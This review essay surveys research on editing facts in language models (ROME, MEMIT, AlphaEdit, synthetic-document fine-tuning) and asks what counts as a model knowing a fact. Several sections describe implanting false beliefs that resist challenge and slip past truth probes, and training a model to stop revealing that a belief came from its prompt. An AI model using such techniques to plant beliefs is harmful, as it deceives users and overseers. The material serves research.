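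They tested the masks on facts not used in training, 1,700 for ROME and 1,000 for MEMIT. Before masking, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2% of cases. After masking, the models preferred it in 68% to 82%, although the masks removed only 4.5% to 15.3% of the layer's weights. The most probable token also matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases, so the masks often restored more than the preference between two candidates.

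The old answers should survive a ROME edit, because ROME adds a term to a weight matrix and subtracting that term would restore the original model exactly. It is more informative that one mask works for many facts it was not trained on, which suggests that the updates depend on much the same weights for different facts. When the researchers applied a mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

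Holmov and colleagues argue that these edits suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP layer's average contribution to the answer's score rose from 0.13 to 4.55, and attention in later layers then added far more than usual to the new answer. The answer's average probability was 0.045 for original facts and 0.87 for edited ones. The masks removed most of the excess attention but left the later MLP contributions much as they were in the original model.

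An edit could add a new fact and leave the old one in place, so the survival of an old answer does not mean that the new one is only a pattern of words. People who learn that a country has moved its capital usually remember the old capital too. The exaggerated probabilities are a better reason for doubt, because they suggest that the model does not retrieve the edited answer the way it retrieves other facts. A signal that strong might also outweigh the effect of a word such as "not", which would explain the negation results, but this explanation has not been tested here.

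### The new answer in the wrong sentences

An edit can also change answers it should leave alone. In an example from *Precise Localization of Memories*, an edit changes the next Olympic host city from Tokyo to Los Angeles. When then asked for the previous host city, models edited with earlier methods such as ROME and MEMIT also answer "Los Angeles".

Ye and colleagues measured how often this happens in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. They asked about a different relation of the edited subject and checked whether the model gave the edit's new answer a higher probability than the correct one. It did in 51% to 67% of cases after ROME edits and 70% to 75% after MEMIT edits, compared with 2% to 6% without editing. When they kept the relation and changed the subject, the error rate was 16% to 21% with either method, not far above the 10% to 16% without editing. The edits therefore often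 affected other relations of the same subject, but had much less effect on the same relation of other subjects.

In the same experiments, ROME and MEMIT passed on 95% to 99% of reworded prompts. But a model that answered "Rome" in every sentence about Canada would pass on all of them, so a high paraphrase score is evidence of a changed fact only if the model also answers other questions about the same subject correctly. CounterFact's locality test doesn't detect this problem because its prompts are about neighbouring subjects.

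Over-editing may occur partly because ROME's and MEMIT's keys leave out the relation, but it also seems to depend on the settings. These methods usually search for the new vector in large steps, with a learning rate of 0.5, and Ye and colleagues found that this produces vectors much longer than the model's normal ones. In the Llama model, lowering MEMIT's rate to 0.01 reduced misplaced answers more than an earlier redesign of the method meant to reduce them. At least some over-editing is therefore a fault of the implementation and is weak evidence about what MLP layers can store.

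### How much newer methods improve

These criticisms may apply mainly to ROME and closely related methods. Newer methods do better, but how much better depends on the test.

*Precise Localization of Memories* introduces a method that selects individual MLP neurons. It scores neuron i for an answer token t by

c = q(i) · (U W)(t, i)

where q(i) is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, W is the second matrix of the MLP layer, and U is the matrix that converts hidden states into token scores. A neuron scores highly if it is active and its output makes the answer more probable. Because the prompt has already named the relation by its last token, a neuron selected there can respond to "next host city" and not to "previous host city".

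After editing with this method, GPT-J gave the new answer for 90.6% of prompts that used another name for the subject, compared with 74.1% after editing with ROME. The improvement was larger for questions about other relations, where the model kept its original answer 84.2% of the time, compared with 37.4% for ROME. Its generated text had a lower entropy score (546 compared with 600), which indicates more repetition. The method chooses neurons by their effect on particular answer tokens, yet its edits behave more like changes of fact than ROME's do, so a method that works on token predictions can evidently produce an edit with roughly the right scope.

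Guo and colleagues edited diffusion language models using either one form of a statement or that form plus versions with parts of the relation hidden. Adding the partly hidden versions raised the success rate on CounterFact paraphrases from 53.7% to 67.9% in LLaDA-8B and from 72.1% to 99.2% in Dream-7B. The models did much worse when they had to answer freely. On paraphrased QAEdit questions that they had originally answered wrongly, the better method produced an answer that was at least partly right in only 25.5% of cases for LLaDA-8B and 39.3% for Dream-7B.

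Some of the best scores come from systems that do not write the new fact into the weights. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, report 89% on rephrased requests with 20,000 to 30,000 edited facts. They train a model once to reason from new facts it is given. For each question, a search program finds the most similar fact in a database and adds it to the prompt. The score shows that the search program can match a reworded question to a stored fact and that the model can use that fact, but it is not evidence of whether an edit to the model's weights would work on reworded questions.

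Ye and colleagues instead argue that the usual tests underestimate even the older methods, because the tests have models complete unfinished sentences rather than answer users in a chat. Their evidence concerns questions that combine an edited fact with another fact, so it belongs in a discussion of an edit's consequences.

### What the new answer is attached to

If an edit only links tokens, the model should still give the new answer when the words stay similar but the meaning changes. Models edited with ROME and related methods often do this. They give the new answer to questions about another relation, and they can learn to answer "English" from a sentence that denies it. An edit that only links tokens should also fail when the same meaning is put in different words, but the evidence for this is weaker. Edits usually carry over to paraphrases, and about three quarters of ROME's edits to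 GPT-J carried over to other names for the subject.

This suggests that these methods attach the new answer to the model's representation of the subject, which is broader than a particular name. They leave out the relation. An edit that links Canada with Rome without specifying that Rome is its capital does more than connect two tokens, but it does not store the full triple (Canada, capital, Rome). Niu and colleagues are therefore right that ROME does not simply replace one fact with another, but they describe what it changes too narrowly.

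The remaining failures are weaker evidence about what an edit changes. Repeating the right name is a fault in the model's writing, and unedited models also struggle to reverse a new statement. Newer methods score better, which shows that editing MLP weights does not have to confuse relations as much as ROME does.

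## Whether a factual edit reaches what follows from the fact

Suppose an edit changes a man's university from Trinity College Dublin to Harvard. The model should then answer "Harvard" however someone words the question. It should also give Cambridge, Massachusetts, instead of Dublin as the city where he studied, and its answer about his birthplace should stay the same.

The question about the city differs from a paraphrase because it has a different answer. A large enough set of word patterns could cover every rewording of "He attended Harvard", since the right response is always "Harvard", the word the edit made more probable. None of those patterns would produce "Cambridge", which requires the model to combine the new fact with one it already had, that Harvard is in Cambridge. If the edit only attached "Harvard" to the man's name, the model would answer "Harvard" when asked for the city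 too.

### Early tests of consequences

*Editing Large Language Models* introduced portability, a score for answers that depend on an edited fact. In the usual version, according to Ye and colleagues, the model continues a sentence such as "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is", and the experimenters check whether it predicts the tokens of the right answer. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) studied the wider changes that an edit should cause. Zhong and colleagues (2023) built MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions, which require two or more facts in sequence. Ye and colleagues report that all of this work found that methods that could change a fact handled its consequences poorly.

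Poor results of this kind have two possible explanations. The edit may have added nothing the model can reason with, or the model may be bad at combining any two facts, edited or not, when it has to answer immediately.

### Multi-hop questions in a chat

Ye and colleagues favour the second explanation. Write φ₁ for the relation between a person and a university, and φ₂ for the relation between a university and its city. The edit sets φ₁(man) = Harvard, and the model already has φ₂(Harvard) = Cambridge. The right answer is

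φ₂(φ₁(man))

If the model has a general ability to apply one relation to the result of another, the edit needs to supply only the first step. Ye and colleagues argue that chat models learn this ability mostly in conversations, so they have little chance to use it when completing unfinished sentences.

They therefore asked edited models multi-hop questions as ordinary chat messages, without further instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 5 for agreement with the new fact, and the researchers rescaled the average to a 100-point scale. They report that human ratings agreed closely with the model's.

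| Model | No edit | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 52.0 | 55.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 60.8 | 65.8 |

The prompt contained only the question, so the improvement comes from the changed weights. When the Llama and Mistral models edited with ROME or MEMIT completed unfinished sentences instead of answering questions, they preferred the answer inserted by the edit to the correct one in 33% to 45% of multi-hop cases. This is like giving Harvard where the sentence calls for a city.

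The scores are averages of ratings that fell mostly at the two extremes. For ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% of the answers received the top rating and 24.2% received zero, so the model usually either used the new fact correctly or did not use it.

When this model answered correctly, it worked through the facts in order 81.3% of the time, compared with 75% before the edit. It seems to use an edited fact in much the same way as a learned one. But writing out the steps makes the test easier. Once the model has written "He attended Harvard", it only has to recall which city Harvard is in, which the edit did not change. The model could therefore pass even if the edit had only linked the man's name to the word "Harvard". Answers that name the city straight away are stronger evidence, and Ye and colleagues also found some of those.

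They also attribute the result to the models' general ability, since MEMIT's score rose from 47 on the model they rank weakest of four to about 61 on the strongest. But MEMIT still scored 47 on a model with only half a billion weights, so advanced reasoning does not seem to be the main requirement.

Fu and colleagues report that their system, whose training included examples from MQuAKE, gets better multi-hop results than earlier methods. They also report 92% accuracy for facts stated in running text, such as news articles. The system puts the new fact in the prompt, so the weights do not have to contain it, but the search program has to find the relevant fact. A question about whether the man ever lived near the Charles River, which flows past Harvard, may not look much like a stored sentence about his education.

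### Edits without an agreed set of consequences

All these tests assume that someone can say what follows from an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) question this assumption in *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing*, pointing out that many edits have no agreed set of consequences. They also compare edited models with an ideal reasoner that adjusts all its beliefs by the rules of probability, and find that the models fall short.

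To see why, suppose a reasoner initially thinks the man is equally likely to have been born in Ireland or the United States. Among comparable people born in Ireland, 10% attend Trinity and 0.1% attend Harvard. Among those born in the United States, 0.1% attend Trinity and 1% attend Harvard. Learning that he went to Trinity raises the probability of an Irish birth from 50% to 99%. If the reasoner then replaces Trinity with Harvard, the probability should fall to 9%.

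A reasoner who has also seen an Irish birth certificate should hardly change its belief about where he was born. If the certificate is 10,000 times as likely to exist if he was born in Ireland as if he was not, the probability of an Irish birth is still about 99.9% after the switch to Harvard. So the belief about his birthplace should stay the same only if the reasoner has other evidence for it. A locality test that counts every change as an error would penalise the first reasoner for correctly revising that belief.

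Other edits leave even the physical consequences open. *Believe It or Not*, by Slocum, Minder and colleagues, asks whether the Earth's year would change if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. The answer depends on the strength of the new force, which the edit alone does not determine. If the Sun's pull on the Earth stays as it is, the year can stay the same. If the Earth's pull on the Moon stays as it is, the Sun's pull on the Earth becomes about 390 times weaker.

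### Implanting a fact through documents

Slocum and colleagues deal with this by writing a description of several paragraphs for each false fact, with background and implications, so that less is left open. One of their 24 facts is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three ways of giving such facts to Llama 3.3 70B:

- **Prompting**: Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
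- **Mechanistic editing**: this is their name for methods such as ROME that directly change selected weights. They used AlphaEdit and split each description into single-sentence facts.
- **Synthetic-document fine-tuning**: they trained the model on 40,000 documents that assume the fact and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They tested generality with tasks that depend on the fact without stating it. For the cake example, the model might write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens may wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each response fit the false fact or the true one. They excluded ambiguous responses, which may make the results look more decisive than they were.

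Prompting and document training usually led the model to apply the false fact in these tasks, except when the fact was blatantly wrong. Mechanistic editing did not, and it often implanted only one aspect or consequence of the fact.

This seems to conflict with the high multi-hop scores for ROME and MEMIT, but the tests used different kinds of edits and questions. Ye and colleagues edited simple triples, which suit these methods, whereas Slocum and colleagues had to break up a narrative. They found that very short sentences lost their connection to each other, while longer ones mixed unrelated context into the vector that AlphaEdit uses as its key. A multi-hop question about a man's studies includes his name, which activates an edit attached to it, but a request for oven software may never contain the words that would activate an edit about cakes.

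Slocum and colleagues also gave AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each fact, but this did not consistently improve the results. For document training, they kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts had generated them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the description. Greater variety made little difference to how well models answered direct questions about the fact, but it substantially improved their performance on indirect consequences.

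Varied documents might help because they lead the model to integrate the fact more thoroughly, as Slocum and colleagues believe, or because they happen to state more of the consequences that the tests ask about. The descriptions already include implications, so the model may be copying some answers from the documents. But the model also uses the fact in programming tasks, which look very different from the documents, so copying is less likely to explain all the results. To rule out copying, researchers could remove every mention of one consequence from the documents and then test the model on it.

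### Resistance to challenge

A model could apply a false fact everywhere and still drop it when someone objects. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

Under this pressure, prompted models often stopped asserting the fact, and AlphaEdit's edits also failed. Models trained on documents mostly kept asserting it and sometimes defended it with details from the invented description. Letting a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reason for up to 1,200 tokens hardly changed its answers on average. In one case it wrote that 350°F was common advice but still answered 450°F.

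To check whether such a model might simply be pretending, Slocum and colleagues instructed an unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the document-trained model still held to the false fact. This counts against pretence, but resistance alone is weak evidence of knowledge. A strongly trained linguistic pattern could survive an objection too, and the supporting details the model gives may be repeated from its training documents.

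### Signs of truth in the activations

Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs inside the model with a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether the model represents a statement as true:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state at the statement's last token, and w and b are fitted to 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers. The result counts in favour of an implanted fact if the probe classifies the false statement as true and the corresponding true statement as false. If each classification were an independent coin flip, this would happen a quarter of the time.

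Models given facts through either prompting or document training usually passed this test, except with the most implausible facts. But prompted models often abandoned the same facts when challenged, so passing the test does not show that a model will stick to a fact.

The researchers therefore gave the probes a harder task. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, added 20 facts without implanting them, and trained probes to separate the false facts from the rest. Each probe was trained on 59 subject areas and tested on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted false facts. They missed those implanted through document training that concerned events after the model's training data ended, and three of five that concerned recent events before that date. By this measure, the most plausible false facts resembled ordinary knowledge.

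When the probe succeeded, it may have detected something other than disbelief. Words expressing surprise were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text, and one probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. The implanted true facts were meant to control for such clues, but may not have accounted for all of them.

### How implausible facts change the result

The false facts ranged from a golfer refusing to join a new tour to gravity following an inverse-cube law. Document training worked well for plausible facts and less reliably for those that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the false gravity law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

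This effect was fairly predictable from the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer, which accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. Implausible facts also needed more varied training documents. For one of them, reducing the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, while keeping the number of training steps the same, lowered the rate of false answers to open questions from 80% to 50%.

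This could mean that the model weighs new information against what it already knows, or that training only changed word patterns, since a pattern that appears throughout the original training text should also be harder to replace. The contradictory behaviour on gravity is more informative. The model had learned to calculate with the new law without losing the knowledge that it is false.

### Deriving consequences from one sentence

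In a November 2026 follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger reduced the risk that the model had learned a fact's consequences from the training documents. They trained one model on documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact before it in a marked part of the prompt. They then tested the model by putting a new fact there that none of its training documents had covered.

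One such fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The model had to name the highest national capital in North America or estimate the elevation of Canada's capital. A response counted as belief only if it followed the false fact and did not cite the prompt as its source.

On simple questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. On causal implications and numerical estimates, a model trained this way came close to models trained separately on documents about each fact, except on events that happened after its training data ended. It also backed down more easily than they did when users objected.

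The unedited model also sometimes answered in line with facts in the prompt, but those answers almost always attributed the facts to the prompt. A model can therefore infer the consequences of a sentence while treating it only as a claim from the prompt. Tests of consequences cannot distinguish this from treating the sentence as true unless they also check how the model presents the fact.

Sutradhar and Roger later rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores further, but they acknowledge that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning it. To check for this, they used a Jacobian lens, which converts a hidden state in the middle of the model into a ranking of words. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model answered. In the original model, but not in the trained models, these words appeared much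 more strongly for a false fact in the prompt than for true facts.

This suggests that the trained models did not internally represent the fact as false. However, the training also weakened this signal for false statements elsewhere in the prompt, so it may partly have made the models less sensitive to falsehood in general. In the same study, models trained separately on documents about a single fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river.

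### Two difficulties for document training

Højmark and Scheurer of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, report in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026) that their models often recalled an implanted fact when asked directly but did not use it in a task where it mattered. For example, a document saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not affect how a model rewrites a web service. A document describing the same kind of service and the exact code that regulators require would be more likely to affect the rewrite.

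Performance improved when the documents resembled the test situation, and improved most when the test prompts came before the documents. Such prompts made some models write like web pages instead of chat assistants. The post gives no success rates for these comparisons, but the dependence on context it describes would be unexpected if the model had fully absorbed the fact. Ordinary knowledge can also fail to come to mind when needed, so edited knowledge may differ from it only in degree.

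*Negation Neglect* raises the more basic objection that training can make a model treat a claim as true even when the training documents say it is false. In its experiments, a large Qwen model was trained on documents that told a false story, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the Olympic 100 metres in 2024, while repeatedly warning that the story was untrue. Across several invented claims, the model treated the claim as true an average of 2.5% of the time before training and 88.6% after. When the same documents were put in its prompt instead, the model recognised the claim as false.

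If document training taught a model what the documents assert, these documents should have taught it that Sheeran did not win. The result resembles the ROME edit that made a model answer "English" after training on a sentence that denied that answer, but here the model gave consistent answers to a broad range of questions. It had learned to apply a claim as widely as a fact, even though the texts denied that claim. A reader discussing *Negation Neglect* on the forum LessWrong argues that document training must therefore work for surprising reasons and may be less dependable in future models.

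### More than one kind of change

These methods differ in how widely an edit spreads and how well it withstands pressure. A model given a fact in a persuasive prompt can work out its consequences, but often gives the fact up under pressure. AlphaEdit changes the weights permanently, but spreads a complex fact less widely than a prompt does. Training on documents often produces edits that both spread widely and withstand pressure. A result for one method is therefore weak evidence about editing in general.

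The comparison is not entirely fair, since document training used about 20 million tokens per fact and AlphaEdit was designed for single triples. But the form of the weight change does not explain the difference. Slocum and colleagues also implanted facts with rank-one adapters, which, like ROME, change a matrix by adding the product of two vectors. These adapters performed much worse than larger ones after one pass through the documents, but well after ten. A weight change this simple can therefore let a model use a fact widely if the training material requires it, although adapters can change many matrices while ROME changes one.

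For Niu and colleagues' argument, this means that ROME's narrow results do not show that changing a model's weights can alter only patterns of words. Document training gives better evidence of a change in what the model can infer, but it does not show that MLP layers store facts, because the adapters can also change attention, as Højmark and Scheurer's did. *Negation Neglect* suggests that even a change with wide consequences can start from claims that appear in the text, whether or not the text endorses them.

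## What a model must do to count as knowing a fact

ROME's edits usually carry over to paraphrases but often fail with synonyms and reversed statements, while training on documents can lead a model to use a false fact in many tasks. Whether either method changes what a model knows depends on what knowing a fact requires. Niu and colleagues conclude, partly from ROME's failures, that MLP weights do not store knowledge. The part of their argument that concerns wording has four steps:

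1. Whoever knows a fact accepts equivalent statements of it.
2. Edited models often fail to accept equivalent statements of the new fact.
3. So the edit did not change the model's knowledge.
4. So MLP weights do not store knowledge.

Niu and colleagues write that a model that knows dentists treat toothaches should also know that dentists treat tooth pain. They add that whatever ROME changes reflects "none of the traditional tautologies" that philosophers since Aristotle have associated with knowledge. They don't list these tautologies, but their tests of synonyms and reversed statements suggest what they mean.

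Niu and colleagues also appeal to substitution *salva veritate*, Latin for "with the truth preserved". They mention it when discussing edits to grammar, where it fits poorly because "The authors is" is ungrammatical, not false. The nearest equivalent for grammar would be that replacing "the authors" with "the pilots" should not change which verb form is right. The standard suits their synonym test better, since "Dentists treat toothache" and "Dentists treat tooth pain" are either both true or both false.

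### Frege's puzzle

Replacing a word with a synonym doesn't change whether a sentence about dentists is true, but it can change whether a sentence about what someone believes is true. In 1892, the philosopher Gottlob Frege pointed out that people who don't realise that the morning star and the evening star are the same object may accept a statement about one and reject the same statement about the other. This is now called Frege's puzzle.

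Suppose Anna knows that dentists treat toothache but has never heard the word "odontalgia", a medical term for toothache. She does not seem to believe that dentists treat odontalgia. Some philosophers reply that she does believe this and only fails to recognise it in those words. On either view, she knows a fact but does not accept an equivalent statement of it, so the first premise is false as it stands.

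A weaker premise is that people who know a fact accept statements they recognise as equivalent. Under this premise, Anna can still know the fact if she rejects "odontalgia", but not if she rejects "tooth pain", which she understands. To apply the premise to a model, we need to find out which expressions the model treated as equivalent before the edit. The unedited GPT-2 XL answered "dentist" for all three terms, and the edit to "lawyer" changed the answer only for "toothache". The edited model therefore seems to fail even under the weaker premise, though the matching answers before the edit don't prove that the model treated the terms as synonyms. It might also have answered "dentist" for a broken tooth.

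The kind of failure matters as well as the number of failures. People sometimes miss a rare synonym, but it would be much stranger for someone told that an actress's mother tongue is not English to conclude that it is English. ROME and similar methods can make a model do this. Knowing a fact involves rejecting statements that conflict with it as well as accepting equivalent ones, and the first premise covers only acceptance. The argument from failed substitution therefore leaves out the best evidence against these edits, which is that the new answer spreads to questions with a different meaning.

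### From a failed edit to the absence of stored knowledge

An edit that changes none of a model's knowledge does not show that the weights contained none. If someone pastes a label reading "Rome" over "Ottawa" on one map in an atlas, the index and the other maps still give Ottawa. The atlas now contradicts itself, so pasting a label is a poor way to revise it, but the atlas did record the capital of Canada.

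The fourth step follows from the third only if ROME would cleanly change any knowledge stored in MLP weights. This is doubtful because ROME's key leaves out the relation, its usual settings produce unusually strong signals, and a mask over the edited weights can often bring the old answer back. How well an edit to one layer works is weak evidence of whether that layer stored the fact.

Niu and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on wording. Suppressing knowledge neurons shifts the model's probabilities but seldom changes which answer is most probable. They argue that if the size of the shift measures how much knowledge the neurons store, this result does not support the claim that the knowledge is stored there. They describe these neurons as places where information is concentrated, while the rest of the model determines the final answer. This is a good objection to the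 idea that two to five neurons contain a fact, but it does not rule out storage across many MLP layers or settle whether the model as a whole knows the fact.

### The same tests on unedited facts

The second and third steps also need an unedited model as a control. If unedited models often change their answers when a question is reworded, an edited model that does so may be no different from them.

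Early models often changed their answers when a fact was reworded. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, compiled 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. For example, a model should name the same television network after "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". They restricted each model to answers that fit the relation, which made the task easier. Even so, BERT-large gave the same answer to both wordings in only 61.1% of pairs. It gave the right answer in at least one wording for 65.7% of the facts, but in every wording for only 29.5%.

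Elazar and colleagues say people rarely contradict themselves in this way, though they give no data for the comparison. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that human beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, but consider them coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models. They used a language model to paraphrase each question, then discarded near-copies and used two automatic checks to remove paraphrases that changed the meaning. When people judged about 1,250 of the remaining pairs, agreement that the two questions asked the same thing was between 92% and 98%, depending on the dataset. The researchers also removed randomness from the models' choice of words, so that differences between answers would come from the wording of the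 questions.

The table shows some of the results for TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The last column gives the percentage of originally right answers that were lost, meaning that the most common result across the paraphrases was a wrong answer or no answer.

| Model and dataset | Right in original wording (%) | Right in every wording (%) | Right answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
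| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 7.6 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 25.0 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.8 | 13.1 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 58.5 | 5.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2 | 44.1 | 10.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 81.8 | 69.8 | 4.4 |

Of the SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly in the original wording, it got about a third wrong in at least one other wording. Larger models were generally more stable, and so were models that reasoned before answering. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar level of variation, with two or more different answers for 15% to 30% of questions on average, although some of its tests measure reading comprehension and not recall.

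A model may answer a question but decline to answer a paraphrase of it, which is not a contradiction. On SimpleQA, paraphrasing the questions raised the share that GPT-4o did not attempt from 55.8% to 63.6% and lowered the share it answered wrongly from 24.4% to 19.1%. An unsure person might also answer a question in one form and decline it in another.

Rewording a question lowers accuracy more, on average, for edited facts than for unedited ones. GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA fell by 0.9 percentage points across paraphrases, because it gained almost as many right answers as it lost. Accuracy after ROME edits fell by 12 to 17 points on reworded QAEdit questions. ROME fits its new vector to one particular prompt, whereas the original wording has no special status for an unedited model.

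The difference is smaller among questions that the models first answered correctly. When QAEdit questions were reworded, a Llama-2 chat model edited with ROME lost about 30% of its correct answers. The unedited Llama-3 8B lost 21.1% of its correct answers on TruthfulQA and 32.4% on SimpleQA, though the SimpleQA figure comes from only 37 questions. The comparison is rough because these studies used different models, questions and scoring methods, but it doesn't clearly show that edited facts are far less stable than unedited ones.

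SimpleQA covers obscure facts, and a model that is unstable on those may be entirely stable on the capital of Canada. The newest OpenAI model in the main comparison, GPT-4.1, dates from 2025. The results therefore show that instability is common for facts a model has barely learned, but they are weaker evidence about well-known facts in current models.

This leaves two ways to apply the first premise. If knowing a fact requires accepting every wording of it, even unedited models do not know many of the facts they get right. The case against stored knowledge would then rest on how unedited models behave, and editing would add little to it. If knowing a fact allows for some failures, an edit does not fall short merely because it fails about as often as facts of the same kind that the same model learned in training, so the two rates need to be compared. Niu and colleagues give the unedited model's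 answers in a few examples but do not report its success rate on the synonym and reversal tests.

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) points out that editing research usually tests a new fact more strictly than the fact it replaces. Researchers count the old fact as known if the model completes one sentence correctly, but they judge the edit on paraphrases of that sentence as well.

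### Knowledge as giving the right answer

The simplest account is that a model knows a fact if it gives the right answer. Fierro and colleagues observe that most tests of models' knowledge use this standard, and that a model passes if it answers even one wording of the question correctly.

Faghih and colleagues similarly treat a right answer for at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but cannot retrieve it reliably. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) is more cautious. It says that a model that fails after an initial success may still have the fact, but that it is inherently difficult to determine directly whether a model knows something.

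Caution is sensible because repeated attempts give a model more chances to guess. A model that guessed independently on each of five wordings, with a 20% chance of being right each time, would get at least one right 67% of the time. In one experiment, Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase a question before answering it, in the hope of recovering hidden knowledge. GPT-3.5 mostly just guessed more often. Its right answers on SimpleQA rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

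A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. GPT-2 XL, for example, seemed to base its answer about where Madame de Montesson died mainly on her French title. An account that counts such answers as knowledge is easy to test, but it does not distinguish knowing a fact from associating words.

### Knowledge as a stable disposition

A stricter account requires the model to answer correctly across many wordings of a question and not contradict itself. Consistency alone is not enough, because in Elazar and colleagues' experiment, a baseline that always gave the most common answer for a relation was perfectly consistent but right only 23.1% of the time.

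Fierro and colleagues develop a demanding version from the work of the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who defines knowledge as true belief and holds that a belief must belong to a coherent system. On their version, a model believes a statement p in the full sense if it meets three conditions:

- It has high confidence in p compared with the alternatives.
- It believes every statement q that follows from p.
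- It believes no statement q that implies that p is false.

The model knows p if it believes p in this sense and p is true. Fierro and colleagues applied this definition to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the statement "Platypuses are mammals". The model's answers stated that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two claims together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by this definition the model does not know that platypuses are mammals.

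The verdict depends on taking "mammals do not lay eggs" to mean that no mammal does, but many people who know about platypuses would say it as a rough generalisation. The second condition is also too strong for human knowledge. Someone can know the axioms of arithmetic without believing every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved.

Fierro and colleagues base a more practical definition on the work of J. L. Austin, treating knowledge as belief that helps someone make correct predictions. Only relevant consequences count, and the definition allows for exceptions. Llama-3 therefore does know that platypuses are mammals, because its belief about eggs is right for most mammals. Tests of an edit's consequences already follow this approach, since they cover only related facts, such as a footballer's new league, not everything the edit implies.

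### Knowledge as a state that guides behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for when a model's internal representation counts as a belief. A representation can satisfy each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy**: the representation should usually mark statements as true when they are true, at least on settled questions that the model should be able to answer.
- **Coherence**: the marking should stay the same when a statement is reworded, and should work for negations and combinations. If the model represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should represent "Paris is not in France" as false.
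- **Uniformity**: the same way of reading the representation should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use**: the model should rely on the representation when it decides what to write.

To illustrate use, they imagine a model that recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If a researcher changes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should recommend something else, perhaps a newspaper. If it still recommends an umbrella, the representation may not affect its decisions.

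None of the criteria is enough without the others. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that classified statements of common facts with more than 80% accuracy. When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%. The probes had apparently detected something that coincided with truth in the original statements. There is some evidence against uniformity, since other researchers found that models represent the truth of affirmative and negated statements about cities differently.

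These criteria require more of an implanted fact than passing a probe test. Slocum and colleagues found that their probes usually classified plausible implanted facts as true, a result that bears on accuracy and coherence. To test use, a researcher would change the model's representation of "bakers bake cakes at 450°F" to false and check whether the model then wrote different oven software.

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to judge a model's beliefs by their accuracy rather than their reasonableness, because accuracy is easier to test and better explains a model's success. But they acknowledge that someone who controls the training data could give a model terrible beliefs, and that for models trained on specially written data, it may be better to ask whether the beliefs are reasonable given that data. Document training uses such data. A model that reads 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F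 has reason to believe them, even though their claim is false.

Their criteria also differ from the knowledge neuron thesis because they apply to belief-like representations, which mark statements as true while the model is running, rather than to where facts are stored. Such a representation could exist even if the information that determines the marking were spread over thousands of weights, so finding one would not show that MLP layers store individual facts.

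### Knowledge as justified true belief

A traditional definition adds that the knower must have a justification. Even without that condition, most experimental edits cannot add knowledge, because the claims they insert are false. An edit that changes the capital of Canada to Rome can at most produce a false belief. It can still remove knowledge, if the model no longer believes that the capital is Ottawa. Edits that correct a model's mistakes, like those in QAEdit, could add knowledge.

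Fierro and colleagues suggest two kinds of justification for a model's belief in a fact. Researchers could trace the belief to training data that clearly states the fact, or the model could give a chain of reasoning whose steps are correct. Llama-3 gives the second kind for platypuses, because it explains which features of mammals they have and which they lack. However, Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a model's plausible justification need not match how it reached its decision.

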